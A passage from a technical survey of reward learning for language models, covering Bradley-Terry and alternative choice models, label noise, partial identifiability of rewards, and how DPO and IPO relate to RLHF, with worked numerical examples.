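*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this weighting implicit hard-example mining, since pairs that the model already orders confidently have almost no effect. But a mislabelled pair looks exactly like a hard one. If an annotator means to choose A over C but clicks C, the gradient step for A's reward changes from +0.14 to −0.86, and it takes about six correct labels to cancel the mistake.

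If annotators click on the wrong response in a tenth of all comparisons, the observed rates fall from 67, 75 and 86% to 63, 70 and 79%, and the corresponding reward gaps shrink to 0.55, 0.85 and 1.30. The ranking of the responses stays the same, but their rewards look closer together than they are. The gaps are also no longer consistent, because the two smaller ones add up to about 1.4 rather than 1.30.

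A small change to the model can allow for such slips. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), where the choosers are language models, assumes that the chooser tosses a coin with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

One slip in ten corresponds to $\alpha = 0.2$. With that value in the loss, the mistaken choice of C over A has a pull of 0.46 instead of 0.86. For a mistake across a gap of 6, the pull drops from almost 1 to 0.02. The right $\alpha$ is hard to find. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) traces wrong labels to fatigue, subjectivity and ambiguous tasks, and warns that corrections based on estimated error rates can be brittle in reward modelling.

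The noise that Bradley-Terry assumes is less harmful, since it mostly affects pairs with similar rewards and averages out with enough data. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), such noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend that the theory predicted still appeared, with a slightly looser fit.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with two options

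Zeng and colleagues show that fitting comparisons is a special case of IRL. They start from the penalised policy $\pi^*$, which they also used to model demonstrators, and let it choose between only two responses. The normalising sum $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w \mid x) + \pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

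If the reference policy is uniform, the last term is zero, which leaves the Bradley-Terry model with rewards measured in units of $\beta$. Maximum-likelihood IRL on demonstrations and reward modelling on comparisons then differ only in the number of options the person chose from.

With any other reference policy, the last term stays. The term makes sense when modelling a writer, who is more likely to produce a common phrasing than a rare one of equal quality. An annotator comparing two responses side by side has no such reason to favour the common one, and the standard reward-model loss omits the term.

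Demonstrations and comparisons can therefore produce different rewards. Demonstration-based IRL gives A, B and C equal rewards if the reference policy already produces them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, because the reward reflects only how the writers depart from that policy. If annotators prefer A to B 2/3 of the time, B to C 3/4 of the time and A to C 6/7 of the time, the comparison-based reward is still higher for A than for B, and higher for B than for C, because it reflects what annotators favour even where the model already produces it. Training on the comparison-based rewards with $\beta = 1$ moves the policy to 78, 20 and 2 per cent.

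*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls RLHF "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense", because its goal is to learn a reward and then solve the resulting decision problem, not to rationalise observed behaviour. But RLHF does rationalise observed behaviour, since it fits the reward model to annotators' choices. Using the learned reward to train a policy doesn't distinguish RLHF from IRL either, since Abbeel and Ng also inferred rewards only to obtain a good policy.

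### Other noise, rankings, ties and margins

In 1927, decades before Bradley and Terry, Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparisons with normally distributed noise. In the form that *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives, response $i$ has an average perceived reward $u_i$ and its own variance $s_i^2$, and

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}}\right),$$

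where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal variances, the choice hardly matters for close pairs. If annotators prefer A to B in 2/3 of cases and B to C in 3/4, Thurstone's model predicts 86.5% for A over C and Bradley-Terry 85.7%. The models differ more for lopsided pairs, where the pull of a wrong label levels off at 1 under Bradley-Terry but keeps growing under Thurstone's model. That makes Bradley-Terry safer when annotators are careless. Thurstone's model is more attractive when some responses are much harder to judge than others, because it can give them larger variances.

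The Plackett-Luce model is the natural extension when annotators rank several responses at once. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, then picks the best of the rest in the same way until none remain. If the annotator picks A first with probability 0.6 and then B over C with probability 0.75, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, is simpler but treats dependent judgements as separate evidence. With the same rewards, three independent comparisons of A, B and C would form a cycle one time in seven. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so Plackett-Luce describes complete rankings better.

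The weakness of Plackett-Luce is that it assumes the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is on offer, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose annotators choose among two near-identical polite emails and one friendly email, and the polite and friendly styles are equally popular. Each polite email would get 25% of the votes and the friendly one would get 50%. Plackett-Luce would then give the friendly email a reward 0.69 higher, although it would tie with either polite email in a direct comparison. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows that this assumption can lead to egregious behaviour when queries offer more than two alternatives. Asking about one pair at a time is safer when responses are near-duplicates.

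*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the standard Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "equally good". Developers can discard ties, but this loses evidence that two rewards are close. Davidson's 1970 extension, which *EigenBench* (2025) uses to compare language models, adds a tie as a third outcome with weight $\lambda \exp\big((r_1+r_2)/2\big)$, alongside the weights $\exp(r_1)$ and $\exp(r_2)$ for a win by either response. With $\lambda = 1$, it predicts ties in 32% of comparisons between A and B and 26% between A and C. When annotators choose between A and B, the odds are still 2 to 1.

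Some annotators also grade how much better a response is. A margin loss uses these grades by subtracting a required minimum $m$ from the reward gap. At a gap of 1.79, setting $m = 1$ raises the pull of a correct label from 0.14 to 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) adjusts the margin for each pair and uses role-playing dialogue as its main example of text whose quality is subjective. Margins are useful if the grades are reliable, but with a margin, the learned gap no longer gives the odds of a preference. Annotators also make errors in grading, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) distinguishes consistent misjudgments of a preference's strength from occasional arbitrary grades, which it treats as the harder problem.

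### Single good or bad labels

Users often click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response without seeing an alternative. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduced a loss for such data, named Kahneman-Tversky Optimization after the psychologists behind prospect theory. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth.

Like direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons, KTO trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Its reward for a response is $h = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and its reference point $z$ is an estimate of the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy. In the simplest version, a response labelled good adds $1 - \sigma(h - z)$ to the loss, and one labelled bad adds $1 - \sigma(z - h)$. Developers can weight good and bad labels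 separately, which, according to *MR-Align* (2025), makes the method robust when one kind far outnumbers the other.

Unlike Bradley-Terry's gradient, the gradient of this loss shrinks when the model gets an example badly wrong. Its size is 0.25 when $h = z$ but only 0.02 for a response labeled good with $h$ four units below $z$. For a Bradley-Terry comparison that is wrong by four units, the gradient's size is 0.98. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) reports that KTO tolerates noisy labels, and the small gradient could explain this. But it also means that a correct label has little effect if the policy makes that response very unlikely.

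Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed preference-based methods in their experiments, but they concluded that no loss is best in every setting. KTO is an obvious choice when a developer has only labels for individual responses. Splitting paired comparisons into separate labels discards the information about which responses were compared with each other.

### From a league table to a regression

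Bradley and Terry's original model assigns a separate score to every competitor. This works for public rankings of chatbots. Sun, Shen and Ton cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores requires at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Separate scores also wouldn't provide a reward for a new response.

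A reward model avoids both problems by computing the score from features of the text. Sun and colleagues call this Bradley-Terry regression and trace it to work by Springall in 1973. The features are an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a prompt and response. If the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the embeddings of the two compared responses. Comparisons involving one response then also inform the scores of responses with similar embeddings, even if no annotator ever compared them.

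Sun and colleagues prove that a reward learned by a neural network on top of fixed embeddings approaches the true reward, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. The error bound contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is roughly the preference rate for a pair. This factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 101 when one response wins 99% of the time, so lopsided pairs are poor evidence of the exact difference in reward between two responses.

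### Is the right order enough?

A reward model often only needs to rank responses correctly, which is simpler than predicting preference rates. In best-of-N sampling, a policy produces N responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Any reward that puts the responses in the right order selects the same one. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency and argue that reward modelling should aim for it rather than for accurate probabilities.

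The argument holds for best-of-N but not for the KL-penalised training in RLHF. If the rewards of A, B and C are changed to 2, 1.9 and 0, their order stays the same and best-of-N still picks A. But with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the best policy's probabilities for A, B and C change from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 49, 44 and 7 per cent. Adjusting $\beta$ can correct a reward whose overall scale is too large or too small, but not one in which the relative sizes of the gaps are wrong.

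If only the order of the rewards matters, a standard classifier may be enough. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two training examples, one labeled a winner and the other a loser, and train a classifier to predict the label. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. If A, B and C are compared with each other equally often, they win 76, 54 and 20% of their comparisons. The log-odds are then 1.16, 0.17 and −1.41. These are in the right order, but the gaps between them are about 1.4 times those of Bradley-Terry.

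This relies on random pairing. Suppose A meets only B, while B meets C in nine comparisons out of ten. A then wins 67% of its comparisons and B wins 71%, so the classifier ranks B above A, even though A usually beats B. Bradley-Terry accounts for the opponents and avoids this mistake.

### The experiments

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, using three open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and fine-tuned versions of each. In place of annotators, they used an existing reward model to compare pairs of responses, and they added errors that were more likely when the two responses had closer scores. They then used each learned reward to choose the best of 500 responses and measured how much this improved the score given by the existing reward model.

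As the error rate rose from 5 to 38% in tests with 40,000 comparisons, the classifiers lost less performance than Bradley-Terry, though Bradley-Terry was better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. In a separate test at a fixed noise setting, the classifiers were consistently better with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The simulated errors had the logistic form that Bradley-Terry assumes, so a wrong noise model can't explain why it did worse, and the classifiers seem to have learned better from limited, noisy data.

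The same study found an advantage in comparing responses to different prompts. Annotators make fewer mistakes when responses differ more in quality. In one calculation, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often similar, so mixing prompts widens the gaps in quality. In the experiments, this substantially improved the reward models. The benefit was largest when the alternative was to compare the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and smaller when it was to compare the best with the worst. However, it is unclear whether people could compare responses to different prompts, such as an answer about tax and a poem, as reliably as a reward model, which can do so without difficulty.

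All these results concern small models on fixed embeddings, whereas developers usually train the whole language model to predict preferences. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on 500 to 10,000 simulated comparisons. The embedding-based models matched or beat a reward model built on Gemma 2B when labels were scarce or poor. They fell behind on the Helpful data, and the Gemma model improved more with additional and cleaner labels. The case for classifiers is therefore weaker when comparisons are plentiful and accurate, conditions in which Bradley-Terry already had the advantage.

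*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) later compared learning from preferences with learning from numerical ratings, using two datasets with the same underlying responses. Regression on the ratings outperformed Bradley-Terry by a large margin across the models tested, although earlier work had found that the two performed similarly for models of about 70 billion parameters. Ratings contain more information than wins and losses, and the preference dataset left out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart, so this result doesn't justify preferring the classifier.

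Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, explain why such results can favor either method. Suppose raters mark every answer to a difficult prompt two points lower. A model that predicts the ratings themselves has to account for this shift, but a model that predicts the difference between two ratings for the same prompt does not, because the shift cancels. But they prove that neither method is always better when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Taking differences removes the bias from such shifts but can make the estimates less precise, so it helps most when raters' standards vary widely from prompt to prompt.

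## How much do demonstrations and comparisons reveal about the true reward?

Even with unlimited data, many rewards would fit equally well, which researchers call partial identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat this ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in that use.

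### Constants and scale

Suppose we add a number $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$, with a different number for each prompt if we like. The predicted comparisons and the best policy stay the same:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}}=\frac{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,Z(x)}=\pi^*(y \mid x).$$

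Doubling both the reward and $\beta$ also leaves the policy unchanged, because $e^{2r/(2\beta)} = e^{r/\beta}$. Demonstrations therefore determine only the ratio $r/\beta$. Comparisons determine the scale of the reward only relative to an assumed amount of noise. With that amount fixed, doubling the rewards would raise the predicted rate of choosing A over B from 2/3 to 4/5. But if the annotators' noise is twice as large as the model assumes, the true reward gaps are twice the fitted ones. This error does little harm when developers tune $\beta$ by trial anyway.

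Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once we know the reward of one reference response. If C has a reward of 0, for example, then B has 1.10 and A has 1.79. This works only if a chain of comparisons links every response to C. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare responses across the two pairs. Adding 3 to the rewards of both C and D then fits the data equally well, but it changes the policy. If the two pairs started with equal rewards, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the combined share of C and D rises from 50% to 95%. Real datasets have many such gaps, which the reward model has to fill by generalising from similar text.

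### Rewards for individual tokens

Token-level rewards are ambiguous in a further way, called potential-based shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with a potential of zero once the response has ended. Then change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by taking action $a$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here are two responses to "The color of the sky", with invented rewards and potentials. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 and the prompt's potential is 0.

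| Tokens | Original rewards | Potential after each token | Shaped rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is, blue, end marker | 0, 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.9, 0 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 1 |
| is, green, end marker | 0, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | 0 |

The totals don't change because each potential is added once and subtracted once. The exception is the prompt's potential, so shaping can shift the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, $-\Phi(x)$, which doesn't affect comparisons between them. But the individual token rewards do change. The original rewards put all the credit at the end of the response, while the shaped rewards put most of it on "blue". We cannot determine from comparisons of complete responses which is right, so learned token rewards are not evidence of which word an annotator disliked.

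### What each kind of data settles

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a reward would leave each kind of data the same. Their theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, including how noisy their choices are. The theorems also allow for random transitions, which add another ambiguity because reward can be shifted among the possible next states without changing its average. In text generation, the current text and the next token fully determine the next state, so this ambiguity disappears.

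| Data | What remains undetermined for text |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from a perfect writer | Any change that keeps the same choices optimal |
| Demonstrations from a noisy writer | Shaping with any potential |
| Noisy comparisons of complete responses, within and across prompts | Shaping with the same potential for every prompt |
| Exact numerical scores for complete responses | Shaping with a potential of zero for every prompt |
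| Noisy comparisons of text fragments | Nothing that could affect a response |
| Error-free comparisons of text fragments | At least the scale, and sometimes everything except the order and sign of the rewards |

If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the potential can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons across prompts would remove this ambiguity, and Sun and colleagues favoured them because they also reduce labelling errors. Comparisons of fragments would determine even the token rewards, but few annotators could make the judgements required, such as whether a word in one sentence is worth more than a word elsewhere.

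Noisy comparisons reveal more about the true reward than error-free ones. If annotators always preferred A to B and B to C, we would learn only the order. If they instead prefer A to B in 2/3 of cases and A to C in 6/7, we also learn how far apart the rewards are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on seeing each pair often enough to measure the rates.

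### Separating goals from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what people's behaviour reveals about their rewards if we don't know how they choose. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. We observe only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. A planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

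We might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
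- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they happen to do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof of this starts with the shortest program for any explanation that fits. Running its planner on its reward produces the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three explanations above. Similarly, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before acting turns a sensible explanation into its opposite. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the opposite.

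Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is far more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The shortest program for human behaviour might itself use goals and mistakes to produce that behaviour, in which case the reasonable explanation would be as simple as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity would not favour the reasonable explanation, and the argument about reversed signs would still hold.

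### An annotator who prefers confident falsehoods

Suppose an annotator chooses a confident but false answer over a correct answer with caveats in 3/4 of such comparisons. At least three explanations fit this pattern.

| What the annotator wants | Reward of the true answer minus that of the false one | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −1.10 | By the Bradley-Terry model |
| Truth | +1.10 | By the Bradley-Terry model, after mistakenly adding 2.20 to the confident answer |
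| Nothing | 0 | By a habit of choosing the confident answer 3/4 of the time |

More comparisons of this kind would measure the 3/4 more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish between the explanations. Standard reward modelling assumes the first explanation. With a uniform reference policy over these two answers and $\beta = 1$, training would then produce a policy that gives the false answer 75% of the time. If the annotator wants the truth, the best policy would give the false answer only 25% of the time.

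One test is to give the annotator a reliable source that shows which answer is false. If they switch to the true answer, most people would conclude that they wanted the truth all along. But the annotator might instead want confidence and have been confused by the source. We can rule this out only by assuming that people choose better when they are better informed. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and argue that we can't learn it from observation alone. They also point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, which means people must already share many such assumptions.

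Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. Her decision process could reveal which is right, but only if we knew what each part of it represented. Asking annotators for their reasons is a rough substitute, and we have to assume they report them accurately.

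Reward learning can still work despite the theorem, because developers never rely on simplicity alone. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, makes the normative assumption that raters choose the better response more often. This assumption rules out the absurd explanations, but it also treats every systematic mistake by raters as a preference.

### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error distorts the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studied which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates none. The Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-term value, identifies the optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every action at least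 sometimes. The annotator above, who usually chooses the worse answer, does not meet this condition. The Boltzmann model ranks all policies correctly only if its sole error is the noise level, and the maximum causal entropy model only if its sole error is the weight on entropy.

None of these models is robust to a wrong transition rule or, outside trivial cases, a wrong discount factor. This is a serious problem in robotics, but it hardly affects ordinary text generation, where the transition rule is known and a reward for the complete response needs no discount factor.

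Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured the size of the errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike. They proved that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, even a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a distance of almost 1. For example, two rewards that rank responses A and B in opposite order can produce nearly the same preferences. Annotators prefer A 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than B's, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower.

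How bad this is depends on why the choice is close. If the responses really are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm, although the distance treats it as a complete reversal because it ignores scale. But annotators may also split almost evenly because they can't spot a serious bug in a program. A small bias can then reverse the learned preference on something that matters a great deal.

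Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inferred reward, but their construction bends the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely in practice. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity, they proved that

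$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ contains the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $c$ measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. Halving the divergence between the true and assumed behaviour halves the bound on the squared error. Intuitively, the assumption requires that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found counterexamples even in simple navigation tasks, but many natural biases satisfied the assumption. In grid worlds and a lunar landing game, with both simulated and human biases, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

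Skalse and Abate object that this proof assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues give a reason to expect that better models of annotators will usually produce better rewards, but Skalse and Abate show that nobody can guarantee this without further assumptions. Neither result helps with a bias as large as the 2.20 in the example above.

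Knowing about a person's bias can help us infer their reward more than removing the bias would. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann choices harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself, and that some irrational behaviour made the reward easier to infer. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and headed for a nearby reward. The Boltzmann model wrongly gave this reward a value nearly as high as that of a distant one the person couldn't see. Similarly, if an annotator reads only the opening of each answer, a standard reward model would learn not to penalise false endings.

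### Narrowing the candidates

Different kinds of feedback can also rule out different rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each detects some change in the reward that the other misses. But they note that most sources miss similar changes within a single environment, so collecting more kinds of data may not help. We learn something new about the annotator who likes confident answers from a fact-checked comparison, but might not from a demonstration by the same misinformed person.

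Plain-language instructions also provide information about the reward. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines them with demonstrations and uses a language model to identify which features the reward should ignore. Clarifying ambiguous instructions improved all three methods tested on preferences absent from training. However, the clarified instructions were correct only 76.4% of the time on average, so they also introduce errors.

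Developers can also restrict the rewards they consider. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) assumes that each response has some features that determine the reward and others that are irrelevant. If only the irrelevant features behave differently across datasets, and the learned features meet some further conditions, the method can recover the relevant features up to a reversible re-encoding. This could remove a preference for confidence that appears in only some datasets. But if annotators reward confidence in every dataset, the method would treat it as relevant.

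### When the remaining ambiguity matters

The constant $c(x)$ matters only when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 5 and 4, two answers to another score 1 and −1, and a developer keeps every answer above 3 as training data. Only the answers to the first prompt pass. Subtracting 4 from both of their scores changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy, but now all four answers fail. The same problem affects a rule that sends low-scoring answers to a person for review. Developers can avoid it by measuring each score relative to a standard response to the same prompt, but the standard responses must then be equally good across prompts.

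A reward learned with one model can also fail to teach another model what the writers prefer. If the reference policy already matches the writers, the rewards learned from their demonstrations are equal for A, B and C. Training on these rewards won't change a model that produces each response a third of the time, even though the writers chose A six times as often as C.

Shaped token rewards are safe only with the discount factor they were shaped for. In the earlier table, suppose the potential after "is blue" is −10 instead of 0.9. The shaped rewards are then 0.3, −10.3 and 11, which still add up to 1. If a developer lowers the discount factor to 0.9 to encourage shorter answers, "is blue" scores −0.06 and "is green" scores 0.04, so the wrong answer scores higher. With the original rewards, the scores would have been 0.81 and 0.

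When a language model uses a search engine, the next state also depends on what the search returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition rule changes, a reward that depends on the next state can be almost arbitrary wherever the old and new rules differ. A reward learned with one search engine might therefore be unreliable with another.

A change of topic can expose an ambiguity in the reward that was harmless before, even if the model and the transitions stay the same. If confident answers are usually correct in the training data, a reward for confidence and a reward for truth fit the data almost equally well and produce similar policies. On harder questions, where confident answers are often wrong, the two rewards favour different answers.

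## Does a fine-tuned language model already contain a reward?

RLHF trains two networks, a reward model and a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the policy alone is enough, because the probabilities of a fine-tuned policy already define a reward. The probabilities of any language model, even a badly trained one, define a reward, so its usefulness depends on how well it ranks new responses.

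### Direct preference optimisation

The derivation starts from the best policy for a reward $r$ under the KL penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

We can't compute $Z(x)$. But a Bradley-Terry comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi$ that we want to train turns the reward-model loss into a loss on the policy itself:

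$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss on a fixed set of comparisons. It requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training, so it needs less memory than RLHF and is much easier to implement, as Zeng and colleagues point out. Self-play fine-tuning, covered in the next section, uses the same log-ratios with demonstrations in place of preferred responses.

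The implicit reward is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those made less likely. Suppose annotators compare responses A, B and C at the rates used earlier, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$. The DPO loss is then lowest when the policy assigns them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The implicit rewards are 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20, the same as those recovered from demonstrations.

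Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The size of the step depends on how strongly the implicit reward favoured the wrong response, as in ordinary reward modelling. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. They recommend using the model that produced the compared responses as the reference policy. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred responses.

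Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for every reward there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. Writing the reward this way fixes that constant so that $Z(x) = 1$. This choice is a convention, so we still can't compare scores across prompts.

### Where DPO and RLHF part

With enough comparisons between all possible responses, DPO and RLHF would have the same solution. Real datasets cover very few responses, and Zeng and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong. The reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each and never produces response 3. The data contain only comparisons in which response 1 is preferred to response 2. With $\beta = 1$, DPO could learn either of these two policies.

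| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible policy | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Runaway policy | 4.9% | 0.1% | 95% | 0.02 | Infinite |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of responses 1 and 2, which is 49 to 1 in both rows. The loss falls towards zero as the probability of response 2 approaches zero, wherever the remaining probability goes. RLHF rules out the runaway policy because its KL penalty is an average over the policy's own outputs, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces.

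Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability. If the reference probability of response 3 were one in a million, the runaway policy's implicit reward would be about 13.8 for response 3 and −2.3 for response 1, so the highest-rated response would be one that no annotator had seen. For RLHF to produce the same policy, its reward model would have to rate response 3 about 16 points above response 1, an extreme error even for unfamiliar text.

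The runaway policy also lowers the probability of the winning response from 50% to 4.9%. Something similar happens in real training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of how the implicit reward of preferred responses can fall.

It is less clear how much this harms DPO in practice. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO and was at least as good at summaries and single-turn dialogue. But in a later comparison reported by Zeng and colleagues on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with 28% ties. They suggest repeatedly collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses, which helps with distribution shift but makes DPO less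 simple.

### When every label agrees

DPO has another problem even when the data cover every response. If annotators always prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B widens, so the best policy never produces B. This holds for every value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. Azar and colleagues raised this objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The problem affects most preference data, because a pair with only one label looks unanimous even if a third of annotators would have disagreed.

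Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error. If $h$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplying by $\beta$, then IPO minimises

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Widening the gap beyond $1/(2\beta)$ now increases the loss. If annotators prefer A at a rate $p$, the best gap is $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy over A and B, IPO gives A a probability of 62% when the labels are unanimous, while DPO gives it 100%. When $p$ is 2/3, IPO gives A 54% and DPO gives it 67%. But IPO has a disadvantage: its gaps are no longer the log-odds of a preference, so we can't read annotators' preference rates from them in the usual way.

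RLHF has the same problem in principle, because a reward model fitted to unanimous labels also widens its reward gaps without limit. But if developers stop training the reward model while the gaps are still moderate, $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves.

### Logits as a value function

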